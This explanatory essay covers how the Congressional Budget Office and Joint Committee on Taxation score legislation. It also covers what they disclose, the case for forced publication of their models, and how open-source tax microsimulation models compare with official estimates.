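# Public auditability of policy analysis, from Congressional Budget Office scoring to AI-generated models

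## What a policy estimate is and what it means to check one

A policy estimate is a calculation of what a law, tax or regulation would cost or achieve if a government adopted it. Legislatures use these estimates to judge whether they can afford a bill, and regulators use them to justify a rule. Few of the people a policy affects could redo the estimate, which may depend on tax records they cannot see, large computer models, and guesses about how millions of people will behave. Public auditability concerns whether people other than the analyst can still check if the analysis is good.

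### Who produces the estimates

The U.S. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to have an alternative to the executive branch's figures. The office has about 270 staff, most of them economists or policy analysts. According to the Congressional Budget Office (2026), it publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year, mainly for congressional committees, and the law requires one for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. CBO makes no recommendations because, it says, policy choices involve value judgments that it should not make. Its estimates are advisory. The House and Senate Budget Committees decide whether a bill complies with budget rules, though they generally rely on the official estimators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (2020).

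The nonpartisan staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a congressional committee that dates from 1926, produce the official revenue estimates for all tax legislation, and the law requires CBO to use them. Who estimates a provision depends more on whether it changes the tax code than on its subject. For the 2022 reconciliation act, a large package of tax and spending measures, JCT estimated the clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the grants.

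Regulatory agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency write cost-benefit analyses, which compare the expected costs and benefits of a rule, in money where possible. The intended readers are the White House office that reviews major rules and the public that comments on drafts, though judges may also read the analyses if someone sues. These analyses cover much more than the federal budget. A rule requiring factories to install filters might cost the Treasury almost nothing, but the agency would still have to count the price of the filters and the illnesses avoided.

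### Baseline, score and the size of the economy

The Congressional Budget Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a cost estimate, known in Washington as a score, as the likely effect of proposed legislation on the federal budget compared with spending and revenue under current law. CBO makes that comparison against its baseline, a ten-year budget projection that assumes current laws generally stay in place. CBO does not try to predict how Congress will change the law, so the baseline is a poor guide to what people expect to happen.

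A policy estimate compares a proposal with a projection of what would happen without it. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2019), for example, measures a proposal against the receipts that present law would bring in later years, not against receipts from before the proposal took effect. A tax cut can therefore score as losing money even though receipts rise every year after it passes, if they would have risen faster without it. Once the cut is law, what would have happened without it is a counterfactual, which analysts can estimate but nobody can observe.

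Most scores are conventional estimates, which hold the size of the economy fixed. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Overview of Revenue Estimating Responsibilities* explains that the committee's staff assume a proposal leaves gross national product, the total income of the country's residents, unchanged. The estimates still allow for many changes in behavior, such as bringing forward a sale to beat a deadline, moving money from one kind of business to another, buying less of a taxed good or finding a way to avoid the tax. It is therefore misleading to call these estimates "static", as people sometimes do.

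A dynamic estimate starts from the conventional one and adds the budgetary effects of changes in the size of the economy. If a tax cut led people to work and invest more, for example, a dynamic estimate would include the tax on their extra income. House rules require this treatment, as far as practicable, for "major" legislation. That includes any bill with a gross budgetary effect of at least 0.25 percent of gross domestic product in any of the next ten years. CBO puts the 2026 deficit at $1.9 trillion, or 5.8 percent of GDP, which implies a threshold of roughly $80 billion for that year. The chairmen of the budget and tax committees can also designate a bill as major. Few bills qualify, but the 2025 reconciliation act did.

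Several smaller conventions shape the number Congress sees. Cost estimates typically leave out the interest on any extra debt a bill would cause. Budget resolutions require JCT to present a single dollar figure rather than a range, and CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. A score of exactly $140 million may therefore look more certain than the people who wrote it think it is.

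### A worked example

Suppose the law taxes a product at $10 per unit and a bill would raise the tax to $12. The baseline has 100 million units sold next year, so current law would bring in $1,000 million. If buyers did not respond to the increase, the new rate would bring in $1,200 million, a gain of $200 million. But buyers usually respond to higher prices. If sales fell by 5%, to 95 million units, revenue would be 95 million times $12, or $1,140 million, and the gain would be only $140 million.

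| Input | Value | Kind | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax per unit, now and under the bill | $10 and $12 | Law | Read the statute and the bill |
| Units sold under current law | 100 million | Data | Compare with sales or tax records, and look at how the analyst projected them forward |
| Fall in sales after the increase | 5% | Assumption | Ask what evidence supports it, such as the effect of earlier tax increases |
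| Revenue and gain | $1,140 million and $140 million | Arithmetic | Multiply and subtract again |

The second row is a little less certain than the word "data" suggests, because next year's sales have not happened yet. But people would be more likely to dispute the third row. Each percentage point of lost sales reduces the gain by $12 million, so if sales fall by *p* percent, the gain in millions of dollars is 200 − 12*p*. The bill raises $176 million if sales fall by 2%, $80 million if they fall by 10%, and nothing if they fall by one sixth. Two analysts who assumed falls of 2% and 10% would publish figures $96 million apart, even if they agreed on the wording of the bill, the sales records and the multiplication.

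A change in the baseline can also change the same bill's score. If CBO revised its projection from 100 million units to 90 million, current law would bring in $900 million and the higher rate, after the same 5% fall, $1,026 million, a gain of $126 million. A journalist comparing the two scores might suspect that someone had pressured the analysts, and would need both baselines to find out.

An official estimate would also adjust the $140 million for its effect on other taxes. JCT generally assumes that higher excise taxes (taxes on particular goods) reduce the income on which people and firms pay income and payroll taxes, and it subtracts the resulting loss. If that offset were a quarter (again an invented figure; JCT updates its own estimate every year), the net gain would be $105 million. Someone who recomputed the tax correctly and got $140 million would differ from the official estimate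 because of this convention, not because JCT had made a mistake.

Real estimates are harder to follow than this one mainly because of their scale. For many tax proposals, JCT uses microsimulation models, programs that apply the tax rules to a large sample of individual returns and add up the results. These estimates use the same four kinds of input, but the returns are confidential and there are many assumptions instead of one.

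### Auditability, and three things it is easily confused with

An analysis is auditable if someone other than its author can find out, with a reasonable amount of time and money, whether it is sound. It is sound if the data are right, the assumptions are defensible on the evidence available when the analyst made them, and the conclusion follows. An office's internal review, however careful, does not make an analysis auditable, because outsiders still have to take the reviewers' word. The check must also be possible in practice. If testing the 5% in the example would take a team of economists two years and the vote is next week, nobody can audit the estimate in time for the vote. The same analysis may be auditable for an economist with a good computer but not for a voter.

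Transparency is different from auditability, though people often equate them. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) objected that greater openness can release a flood of unsorted information, which confuses people unless they can sort and assess it. She thinks people need to be able to trace a particular claim to a particular source and then run some checks on that source. The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), by a working group that included O'Neill, turned the objection into four requirements for scientific data: people must be able to find the data (accessible), understand them (intelligible), judge their reliability and the competence and interests of those who produced them (assessable), and put them to new uses (usable).

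The requirements apply easily to the invented tax. Posting "sales response: 5%" on a website makes the assumption accessible, and a sentence explaining what it means makes it intelligible. It becomes assessable only when the analyst adds where the 5% came from, who did the underlying study and who paid for it, and usable when the reader has a spreadsheet to try 2% or 10%. An agency could publish ten thousand pages without making its assumptions assessable. It could also meet that requirement with very little public disclosure if an independent examiner had access to the confidential returns and the authority to report errors, although the public would then depend heavily on the examiner.

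A stronger worry is that pressure to disclose can distort what analysts disclose. *Transparency is Surveillance* (Nguyen, 2021) develops O'Neill's charge that transparency leads people to hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. Experts must explain themselves to people outside their field, and may be unable to put their actual reasons in terms those people understand. An analyst who chose 5% partly from long experience of similar taxes might cite a convenient study instead. An auditor would then be checking a justification that had little to do with the number. This does not seem to be a good argument for secrecy in budget scoring, because much of the work consists of data and formulas that an analyst can simply hand over. But the worry does apply to the judgment calls, which matter most.

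Accuracy, meaning how close an estimate comes to what happens, is a separate matter. A sound estimate may miss, and a guess may turn out right but leave an auditor nothing to examine. Suppose the $12 tax passes and an unforeseen recession would by itself have cut sales to 95 million units. The tax then cuts them by the predicted 5%, to 90.25 million, and receipts come to $1,083 million against a projected $1,140 million. The projection was $57 million too high, yet the response assumption was exactly right and the tax raised $133 million more than the old rate would have. But the 95 million is what sales would have been at the old rate, which nobody can observe, so this defense is itself an estimate that somebody would have to check.

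People can trust for bad reasons. At a 2009 symposium at Gresham College in London, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill cited a British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Such figures do not help anyone decide whether to believe a particular doctor. Supposedly canny professionals trusted the fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents mistrusted a measles vaccine that was much safer than the disease. In her view, audit should be linked to trust only because auditors who do it well reveal who is trustworthy, and forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is well-grounded only if the trusted party is trustworthy, but it can sometimes be justified even when that party is not. A citizen might,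 for example, have had good reason to believe a careless score. A poll showing high or low public confidence in CBO would therefore be weak evidence about its numbers.

Auditing does not remove the need for trust, because people can always ask who checks the auditors. O'Neill accepted this and thought the question had no complete answer. A citizen who believes the $140 million estimate because three economists checked it now trusts those economists. That is probably an improvement, particularly if the three were keen to find errors in each other's work. The improvement is much smaller if all three took the 5% from the same study. O'Neill made a similar point about news, remarking that reading extra copies of a newspaper does not make its reports more credible.

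### Who could do the checking

*Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Possible auditors of a policy estimate differ in how much of the forum's role they can perform.

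Rival experts in universities, think tanks or other government offices are the most likely to spot a bad assumption. They can publish a different number, but they usually cannot force a response. Courts can require a regulatory agency to respond and can set its rule aside, though few judges are economists. Journalists can question officials and make an error embarrassing, but they mostly rely on rival experts for technical points.

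Lay citizens have the strongest claim to an explanation but the least time to study it. According to the Royal Society, non-experts, including professional scientists from other fields, have to rely on peer review to judge whether a source is scientifically competent. O'Neill saw a related difficulty in accountability systems generally: the evidence that managers or regulators need to hold somebody to account may be useless to the wider public, and simplified versions such as school league tables depend for their readability on assumptions that limit their worth.

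Other AI systems are the newest candidates for checking policy estimates. A system that could read a model's code and documentation in minutes might let newspapers and citizens' groups afford some checks that they cannot today. But somebody would have to establish that system's reliability too. Provenance is also a difficulty. In a review of O'Neill's later book on digital communication, Ugur Aytac describes O'Neill's concern that people who do not know where a message came from cannot check its originator's credentials or conflicts of interest. Readers of an unsigned analysis of uncertain origin have the same problem, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

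### The checks and the questions they answer

No single test covers all four kinds of input in the tax example. Rerunning a spreadsheet tests the arithmetic and leaves the 5% where it was. The main checks answer these questions:

- Disclosure: what did the analysts publish, and can an outsider assess it?
- Reproduction: does the same code, run on the same data, give the same numbers?
- Replication: does an independently built model, or a different set of data, give a similar estimate?
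- Comparison with outcomes: how close did earlier estimates come to what happened?
- Challenge in court: did the agency give a reasoned basis for its decision in the record?
- Lay panels: can ordinary citizens with time and access to experts judge which claims deserve belief?
- Traceability: which source, and which person or system, did each claim come from?
- Decomposition: can people split the analysis into smaller claims and check them one at a time?
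- Verification by a weaker judge: can a person or system that could not have produced the analysis still tell whether it is sound, for instance by hearing two AI systems argue opposite answers?

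## What the congressional scorekeepers disclose

Disclosure means publishing something about an estimate so that outsiders can read it without asking anyone's permission. The other checks all depend on it to some degree, because nobody can rerun code or dispute an assumption that they have never seen. But the word covers very different amounts of information. For the invented tax, which raised an extra $140 million after a 5% fall in sales, an office could publish any of these:

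- The number: the bill would raise $140 million.
- The method in prose: analysts projected sales, reduced them to allow for the higher price, and multiplied by the new rate.
- The data: the sales records behind the 100 million units.
- The code: the spreadsheet itself, with its formulas.
- The judgment calls: why the analysts chose 5%, and which other figures they considered and rejected.

An office can publish the code and still say nothing about its judgment.

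### What CBO and JCT publish

CBO releases all of its formal cost estimates. In a progress report, CBO (2026) counted 779 of them for 2025, along with 102 reports, working papers and other products. Many estimates include a "Basis of Estimate" section on the data, reasoning and main uncertainties, according to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), its written replies to members of the House Budget Committee.

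One of those replies concerns the 2025 reconciliation act, which ends health insurance tax credits for several groups of immigrants from 2027. CBO estimated that ending the credits would save about $70 billion over ten years. When a member asked how many people this would affect, CBO described its steps. It counted the people in those groups from immigration and State Department data, adjusted the count to fit its population projections, narrowed it to people who met the income and other tests, and applied an enrollment rate. CBO assumed that recent immigrants use federal benefits less than similar people born in the United States, and it cited three studies. A reader can follow every step and look up the studies but cannot redo the calculation, because the reply does not give the enrollment rate.

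CBO sometimes turns a judgment into a published rule. When an administration has formally proposed a regulation but not finalized it, CBO typically includes 50 percent of the regulation's estimated budgetary effect in its baseline. A reader who thinks the regulation is nearly certain to take effect can double that figure.

CBO's annual report on its openness, *Transparency at CBO* (April 2026), lists 11 kinds of activity, including testifying, explaining methods, releasing data, publishing code, reviewing the accuracy of past projections and meeting members of Congress. Most of these help people understand an estimate, but only the data (51 files in 2025) and the models and code would let an outsider rerun any of the analysis.

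The code is where CBO has changed most. By April 2026 it had 25 repositories, or folders of code and related files, on the public site GitHub. Ten contained models that it released between February 17 and 24. The best known are probably the model of how tariffs affect the budget and the one that projects the balances of the Social Security trust funds. Others cover:

- temporary increases in Medicare's payments to physicians
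- the effect of permitting rules on private investment
- state unemployment rates, which determine who qualifies for extended benefits
- the uncertainty of CBO's forecasts of unemployment, inflation and interest rates
- the discount factors that CBO derives from its forecasts of Treasury yields

The remaining three cover narrow topics: maintenance delays on Navy ships, revenue from civil settlements over sanctions, and sales from the national oil reserve. The number of repositories also slightly overstates how much CBO discloses, since several contain only code for preparing data, such as one that adds diagnoses to Medicare records.

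CBO keeps its work on unpublished proposals confidential so that members can develop and revise legislation. Once the text of a proposal is public, CBO will share its preliminary figures with any member or congressional staffer who asks. It does not publish these figures, partly because they may be piecemeal or apply to a version the committee has since changed. The public may therefore see no estimate until after a committee has voted.

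### The large models that stay closed

*Transparency at CBO* mentions the agency's health insurance simulation model and microsimulation tax model, both of which matter a great deal for major bills, but lists no code for either. CBO does publish some parameters for the tax model. Outsiders can also rerun the smaller model of private insurance premiums that supplies growth rates to the health insurance simulation, so they can check that input but not how the simulation uses it.

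JCT discloses less than CBO. *A Good Start*, an essay from about March 2026 in a critical series called "Checking the Scorekeepers", praises CBO's February release and calls JCT a "black box". That is somewhat unfair, because JCT publishes general descriptions of its methods, including a 2024 overview of how it analyzes effects on the economy. But readers can't learn from a general description why JCT estimates that a particular tax provision will cost $90 billion rather than $60 billion.

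| Level | CBO | JCT |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Publishes all formal cost estimates | Publishes estimates for tax legislation |
| Method in prose | Explains many estimates individually and writes technical papers | Publishes general accounts of its methods |
| Data | Releases projections and many supporting files, but not restricted records | Keeps the tax returns behind its models confidential |
| Code | Has released many smaller models, but not the largest | Had nothing to match CBO's release by March 2026, according to *A Good Start* |
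| Judgment calls | Explains some in detail and others only in outline | States general conventions |

The gap at JCT matters because tax provisions can make up most of a score. *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*, an analysis by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), reports CBO's projection that the 2025 reconciliation act, also known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, will reduce revenue by $4.9 trillion and spending by $1.2 trillion from 2026 through 2035. Most of the revenue loss comes from tax provisions, which JCT estimates, so the largest part of the score would remain closed even if CBO published all of its own code.

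### How CBO documented the 2025 reconciliation act

The best example of CBO's disclosure in prose is *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects of the 2025 Reconciliation Act* (CBO, 2026). This working paper sets out CBO's equations, gives most of the numbers in them, and cites the research behind many of the agency's choices.

CBO's estimates for the first few years depend mainly on how much of each extra dollar people spend. CBO assumes that a temporary, one-time dollar leads to 85 cents of extra spending in the poorest third of households, 40 cents in the middle third and 29 cents in the richest third. It says recent research led it to use smaller responses than in its earlier work. It then divides households into those that cannot borrow or save, which spend the whole dollar, and the rest, which spend 2 cents of it. If *m* is the average amount spent per dollar,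 the share of households that cannot borrow or save is (*m* − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 85 percent for the poorest third. To account for later effects on output, CBO multiplies the resulting first-round spending by a factor that adds up to 1.15 over four quarters. The published range for that factor is 0.38 to 1.90.

The treatment of government debt is just as easy to follow. CBO estimates that each additional percentage point of debt relative to GDP eventually raises the interest rate on ten-year Treasury notes by almost 0.02 percentage points. A one-percentage-point increase in that rate would reduce private investment by 4.6 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives a fall in investment of almost 0.1 percent. An economist who thought the interest rate effect should be 0.03 could replace the 0.02 and get about 0.14 percent without seeing any code.

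According to CRFB, CBO projected that stronger growth under the act would reduce deficits, excluding interest, by $280 billion from 2025 through 2034, but that higher interest rates would add $405 billion to interest costs. Including these economic effects therefore raised the act's estimated cost by about $125 billion, although dynamic scoring is commonly expected to make tax cuts look less expensive.

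The paper is less exact about some of the judgments. To estimate how new work requirements in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, the federal food aid program) would affect employment, CBO started from a 4 percent increase in the labor supply. It based that figure partly on a study of childless adults in Virginia who were just above or below the age at which the requirements stopped. It then adjusted the figure because more of the people affected by the new law would already meet the requirements, and again because parents would lose only the adult part of their benefit. CBO gives sensible reasons for both adjustments but not the size of either, so a reader cannot tell whether the final figure of "slightly less than 4 percent" is 3.9 or 3.6.

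CBO's written explanation of its estimates for the bill is brief where the evidence is weak. It names three areas of particular uncertainty: work requirements in SNAP and Medicaid, auctions of radio spectrum, and how states respond to changes in federal policy. In a presentation about an earlier version of the bill, CBO (2026) lists $66 billion of SNAP savings from macroeconomic effects, which include labor supply and state responses.

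The paper links to the source code for one component, a model of how taxes affect investment, but not for the large model of the economy that combines the pieces. It appeared in February 2026, more than seven months after the act became law. CBO had published a dynamic estimate of the House version and a slide deck on SNAP in June 2025, so Congress had some information when it voted, but the full account came too late for anyone to use in arguing for or against the bill. *How CBO Estimated the Effects of the 2025 Reconciliation Act on the Labor Supply* (Bart, Falk and Mok 2026) has since given a fuller account of the labor supply estimates.

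### The case for forcing publication

Critics want Congress to replace this discretion with a rule. Their main complaint in *A Good Start* is that outsiders cannot trace an estimate from the released models, which are parts of a larger system, to the final score. The tariff model is useful, for instance, but outsiders also need to know how its results enter the wider budget projections. The critics think a trillion-dollar score should meet at least the standard of leading economics journals, which already ask authors to supply code and data with their papers.

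Outsiders use what CBO releases. In a question to CBO, Representative Lloyd Smucker pointed out that the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, had used the code for CBO's investment tax model to build its own open-source model.

The main proposal, the *CBO Show Your Work Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would require CBO to publish every model and data preparation routine it uses to estimate the effects of legislation. For each estimate, CBO would also have to publish the data, programs, assumptions and other details "in a manner sufficient to permit replication" by outsiders. This is mostly a demand for reproduction, despite the word "replication". Where the law forbids CBO to disclose data, the agency would list the variables, give averages, standard deviations and correlations as far as the law allowed, cite the law, and say whom to contact about access. The requirements would begin six months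 after enactment.

Members have regularly introduced versions of the bill since 2017, without success. LegiScan's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2023) page lists 25 Republican sponsors and no Democrats for the 2023 version, and BillTrack50 (2025) lists the current version as still in committee. Oddly, the bill covers only CBO, although JCT discloses less. *A Good Start* recommends that Congress extend it to JCT.

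### Confidential data

CBO's strongest reply is that the law prevents it from publishing some models at all. The agency cannot post people's tax returns or medical records. Even without those records, users could combine a published model with CBO's published projections and work backward to the restricted inputs. Suppose a single company made all 100 million units of the taxed product and its sales were confidential. Anyone who had the formula and the projected $1,000 million in revenue could divide by the $10 tax per unit and learn the company's expected sales.

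Protecting confidential data is a good reason to withhold some models, particularly those that rely on prices or sales from a handful of firms. It seems a much weaker reason to withhold models that add up a large sample of tax returns, since a national total reveals very little about any one taxpayer. CBO could often publish the code for such a model with an artificial dataset, so that outsiders could read the rules and look for mistakes. As CBO notes in its written answers, however, independent analysts would still need their own legal access to the data to reproduce its results.

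The summary statistics in the Show Your Work Act would not solve this. For example, four taxpayers with incomes of $20,000, $20,000, $80,000 and $80,000 and four with incomes of $8,000, $50,000, $50,000 and $92,000 both average $50,000, with a standard deviation of about $30,000. Yet a surtax on incomes above $60,000 would apply to two people in the first group and one in the second. Tax and benefit rules have many such thresholds, so averages and correlations cannot replace the records. The better remedy is probably to give more independent researchers secure access to the records. CBO notes that Congress could make tax data more accessible to them.

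### Cost and speed

CBO receives more requests than it can handle. It produced 779 cost estimates in 2025, about three per working day, and also received thousands of requests for technical help. Code that one analyst understands may need weeks of cleaning and documentation before others can use it. CBO says it leaves numerical ranges out of most cost estimates because calculating them would substantially delay the work, and fully documenting every estimate might do the same.

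But the recent releases suggest that priorities matter as well as resources. According to *A Good Start*, CBO had six repositories in the summer of 2025, after about five years on GitHub. It then published ten models in eight days. CBO may have spent months preparing them, and many are small, so this pace is a poor guide to how quickly it could release the health insurance simulation. Still, the February release would have been hard to predict from CBO's earlier record or its account of its constraints. The agency also now lets its staff use AI tools to write code and documentation, which should make some of this work easier.

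The cost argument is therefore persuasive against applying the Show Your Work Act to every estimate within six months, but much less so against a requirement limited to the regular budget projections and the few very large bills each year, especially if Congress paid for the extra work. CBO suggests dedicated funding. For a fast-moving bill, the agency could publish its main assumptions with the score and the cleaned-up code some months later. The code would come too late for the first vote, but because CBO reuses its models, critics could correct mistakes before the next bill.

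### Judgment that is not in the code

Some estimates depend mainly on what an analyst expects officials to do. The 2022 reconciliation act required the Department of Health and Human Services to negotiate some Medicare drug prices but left it considerable discretion, so CBO had to anticipate, among other things, how the department would identify the drugs. Publishing the code would not show whether CBO's expectations were sound. CBO says its models range from spreadsheet calculations to large simulations, so publishing a model will sometimes mean publishing a short spreadsheet in which the important decisions have already been entered as inputs.

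This shows that a rule about code alone would disappoint its supporters, but it is no reason to leave the judgments out. A short spreadsheet should be among the easiest things for CBO to publish, at least when it contains no restricted data, and an analyst can note the source and the range that seemed reasonable next to each important input. For the SNAP estimate, three more numbers would have been enough: the size of each adjustment and the final percentage. The Show Your Work Act covers assumptions but does not mention the reasons for them. Nguyen's worry that experts invent reasons for outsiders applies here, and Congress could not easily outlaw the practice, but an analyst who cannot fully explain a number can still say that it was a judgment call.

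### Writing bills to suit the model

The remaining objection is that openness would help people cheat. Suppose the model for the invented tax assumes that buyers always buy the same size package. A drafter who read the code could exempt small packages, knowing that the model would count only the few sold today as exempt. The official estimate might stay close to $140 million, even though many buyers would switch to small packages and pay no tax.

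Drafters can already do a fair amount of this. Because scores usually cover ten years, Congress can make a bill look cheaper by ending a tax cut early or delaying a cost. Committee staff can also get confidential preliminary figures from CBO, revise a proposal and ask again. They might discover the exemption this way without seeing the model, while the bill's opponents could not find out why the score had barely changed.

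Publishing the code would still make the problem worse in one respect, because CBO's staff can answer only so many requests, while someone with the model could test thousands of versions of a bill overnight. Critics could search the same code for any weakness that a bill exploited, and CBO could correct it, but they might not find it before the vote. CBO could also keep the right to depart from a published model when a bill exploits an obvious flaw, provided it explained the change.

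A related problem has arisen in the Netherlands, where the government's economic forecasting bureau, the CPB, has estimated the effects of party manifestos before parliamentary elections since 1986. Parties that choose to take part submit detailed proposals, see provisional results in confidence, and can revise their plans before the bureau publishes all the results together. Dutch critics have long complained that this encourages parties to write manifestos that score well in the CPB's models and to neglect benefits the models do not capture.

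The parties do not need the source code for this, because they learn much of what they want to know from repeated scoring. Closed code would therefore not protect CBO from the same behavior. The Dutch system does have an advantage over the American one, because every participating party gets the same opportunity to revise and voters can compare the results side by side before they choose. In Washington, the members who control a bill can learn a good deal about how it will score while everyone else waits for the text.

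## Reproducing official estimates with open-source models

When an office publishes its code, as CBO has for some of its smaller models, outsiders can reproduce an estimate by rerunning that code. They can also replicate it with their own model or data. Neither test shows that the estimate is valid, meaning close to the policy's actual effect.

For the invented tax, anyone who reruns the analyst's spreadsheet should get $140 million. A second team with its own sales survey might get $132 million, and the two teams could then look for why their estimates differ.

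### What rerunning the code catches

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in *Growth in a Time of Debt* that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper to argue for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried and failed to reproduce the figure from public data. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and he found that a formula stopped five rows too early, leaving five countries out of the average. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) put the correct figure at growth of 2.2% a year.

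Herndon found the mistake because his own attempt to reproduce the result had failed and he could then read the spreadsheet's formulas. Rerunning the spreadsheet would not have revealed the mistake, since the result would have been −0.1% every time.

The formula error also accounted for only 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two figures. Most of the rest came from missing years of data and Reinhart and Rogoff's weighting of countries. They gave New Zealand's single year of high debt, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, as much weight as Britain's 19 years, when growth averaged 2.4%. The average of those two countries is −2.6% if each country counts equally and 1.9% if each year does. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended the weighting, which does stop one country's long episode from dominating the average. Critics could see the weighting in the spreadsheet, but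 they could not use the spreadsheet to determine who was right about it, or whether debt slows growth or slow growth creates debt.

The epidemic model behind Imperial College London's report of March 2020 passed a reproduction test, but serious doubts remained. The report projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody acted against covid-19, and it helped persuade the government to impose a lockdown. When Imperial released a tidied version of the code, some programmers said it was too badly written to trust. Stephen Eglen, a computational scientist at Cambridge, then reran the analysis and got numbers mostly within 5% of the published ones. Small differences were expected because the model simulates infections at random.

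Eglen rebutted the charge that nobody could reproduce Imperial's numbers, but did not test the model's inputs. Edeling and colleagues (2021) later varied the inputs and found that 19 of the model's 940 parameters mattered most, and that the model could magnify uncertainty about them by up to 300%. Someone using Imperial's parameter values could reproduce the report perfectly without noticing this.

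### How a tax microsimulation works

Nobody outside JCT can recalculate a tax score, as Herndon did with Reinhart and Rogoff's debt paper, because JCT doesn't release its code or the tax returns it uses. But outsiders can build similar models. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington think tank, explains how it does this in *Brief Description of the Tax Model* (2026).

The work starts with a sample of tax returns. The most recent public use file from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for 2015, contains 207,696 records. To protect taxpayers' privacy, the IRS removes or blurs some information. It gives only broad age ranges, limits the number of dependents on each record, and merges 1,124 records with extremely large amounts into four.

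Modelers have to fill these gaps with estimates, a step they call imputation. For its newest database, the Tax Policy Center assigns ages using IRS tables and replaces the four merged records with very large returns from 2001 to 2007, scaled up to 2015 levels. It also uses a Census Bureau survey to add people who file no return. For now, the center's model runs on an older database that it built from the 2006 file.

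Next, the modelers age the data so that old returns represent a later year. They multiply the dollar amounts on each record by the growth in that kind of income, then adjust the weights (the number of taxpayers each record stands for) until the totals match published statistics or CBO's projections. A tax calculator then computes the tax on every record under both current law and the proposal. The modelers allow for changes in behavior, multiply each record's change in tax by its weight, and add up the results.

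Suppose a 2015 return shows taxable income of $2 million and represents 100 taxpayers, and a bill would raise the top income tax rate from 37% to 39.6%. (Apart from the two rates, the numbers are invented.)

1. Aging raises the income by 50%, to $3 million, and the weight to 120.
2. If the top bracket starts at $700,000, the calculator applies the extra 2.6% to $2.3 million, which adds $59,800 of tax.
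3. The taxpayer now keeps 60.4 cents of each extra dollar instead of 63 cents, about 4.1% less. With an elasticity of 0.2, meaning that reported income falls by 0.2% for each 1% fall in the share kept, income falls by about $25,000 and the tax on it by about $10,000. The gain is now $50,000.
4. Multiplying by 120 gives $6 million.

The estimate for the whole bill is the weighted sum of the changes in tax across all the records, Σ *w*ᵢ[*T*₁(*y*ᵢ′) − *T*₀(*y*ᵢ)], where *w*ᵢ is the weight of record *i*, *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the tax under current law and under the bill, and *y*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ′ are income before and after people respond.

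Raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.4 would reduce the $6 million to about $4.8 million without changing the tax calculator. The 0.2 is not extreme, since the Tax Policy Center uses it for the highest-income 0.1% of taxpayers when the 2017 tax law, which restricted many deductions, is in effect, and 0.25 otherwise.

### Two open models against JCT

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has begun using two open-source tax models to give congressional offices early, unofficial estimates. The models are Tax-Simulator, from the Budget Lab at Yale, and Tax-Calculator, from the Policy Simulation Library, a collection of open-source policy models. CRS's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) tested both with their default settings.

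CRS first compared the models' estimates with JCT's for six existing provisions. Most are tax expenditures, the revenue the government loses through special deductions, credits and rates. The table gives the figures for 2026 and 2029 in billions of dollars.

| Provision | Tax-Simulator | Tax-Calculator | JCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rates on capital gains and dividends | 291.2 / 261.1 | 290.0 / 259.6 | 252.3 / 252.1 |
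| Child tax credit | 135.9 / 145.1 | 142.5 / 155.2 | 128.4 / 131.5 |
| Earned income tax credit | 71.6 / 72.0 | 73.6 / 77.6 | 67.2 / 67.8 |
| Section 199A deduction, for owners of businesses taxed on their owners' returns | 70.1 / 80.6 | 62.0 / 68.3 | 76.4 / 80.8 |
| Net investment income tax, an extra 3.8% on higher-income people's investment income | −57.3 / −55.6 | −75.7 / −71.2 | −61.4 / −64.2 |
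| Deduction for state and local taxes | 60.0 / 69.2 | 55.5 / 64.6 | 59.5 / 65.5 |

The net investment income tax has a minus sign because it raises money. On average, the 2026 figures from Yale's Tax-Simulator differ from JCT's by about 7%, and those from Tax-Calculator differ by about 14%. For 2029, however, Tax-Calculator is closer to JCT on three of the six provisions.

JCT's figures are not definitive either. Treasury staff can also use confidential tax returns, but their 2026 estimate for the lower rates on capital gains and dividends is $172 billion, compared with JCT's $252 billion. For the child tax credit, Treasury estimates $91 billion and JCT $128 billion. Across the five provisions that both offices estimate, Treasury's figures differ from JCT's by an average of about 18%, more than either open model's do. This is probably partly because the two offices define some tax expenditures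 differently.

CRS also compared total revenue and found that both models project about 9% less individual income tax than CBO from 2026 through 2035, and 7% to 11% less payroll tax. The models leave out some sources of revenue, such as income taxes paid by estates and trusts, but come close to CBO on the individual returns they cover. According to CRS, the gap does not undermine the models' cost estimates, because the same items are missing from both the current-law run and the reform run. That seems right as long as the reform does not change the missing items.

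### Eleven tax changes

CRS then used both models to estimate 11 hypothetical changes, each starting on January 1, 2026. The figures below are ten-year totals in billions of dollars, with a minus sign for lost revenue. The last column is Tax-Calculator's figure divided by Tax-Simulator's.

| Change | Tax-Simulator | Tax-Calculator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the top income tax rate from 37% to 39.6% | 459 | 465 | 1.01 |
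| Cut all seven income tax rates by 2 percentage points | −2,894 | −2,927 | 1.01 |
| Tax capital gains and dividends as ordinary income | 2,827 | 2,772 | 0.98 |
| Cut the top rate on capital gains and dividends from 20% to 18% | −220 | −122 | 0.56 |
| Raise the 199A deduction from 20% to 25% of business income | −199 | −67 | 0.34 |
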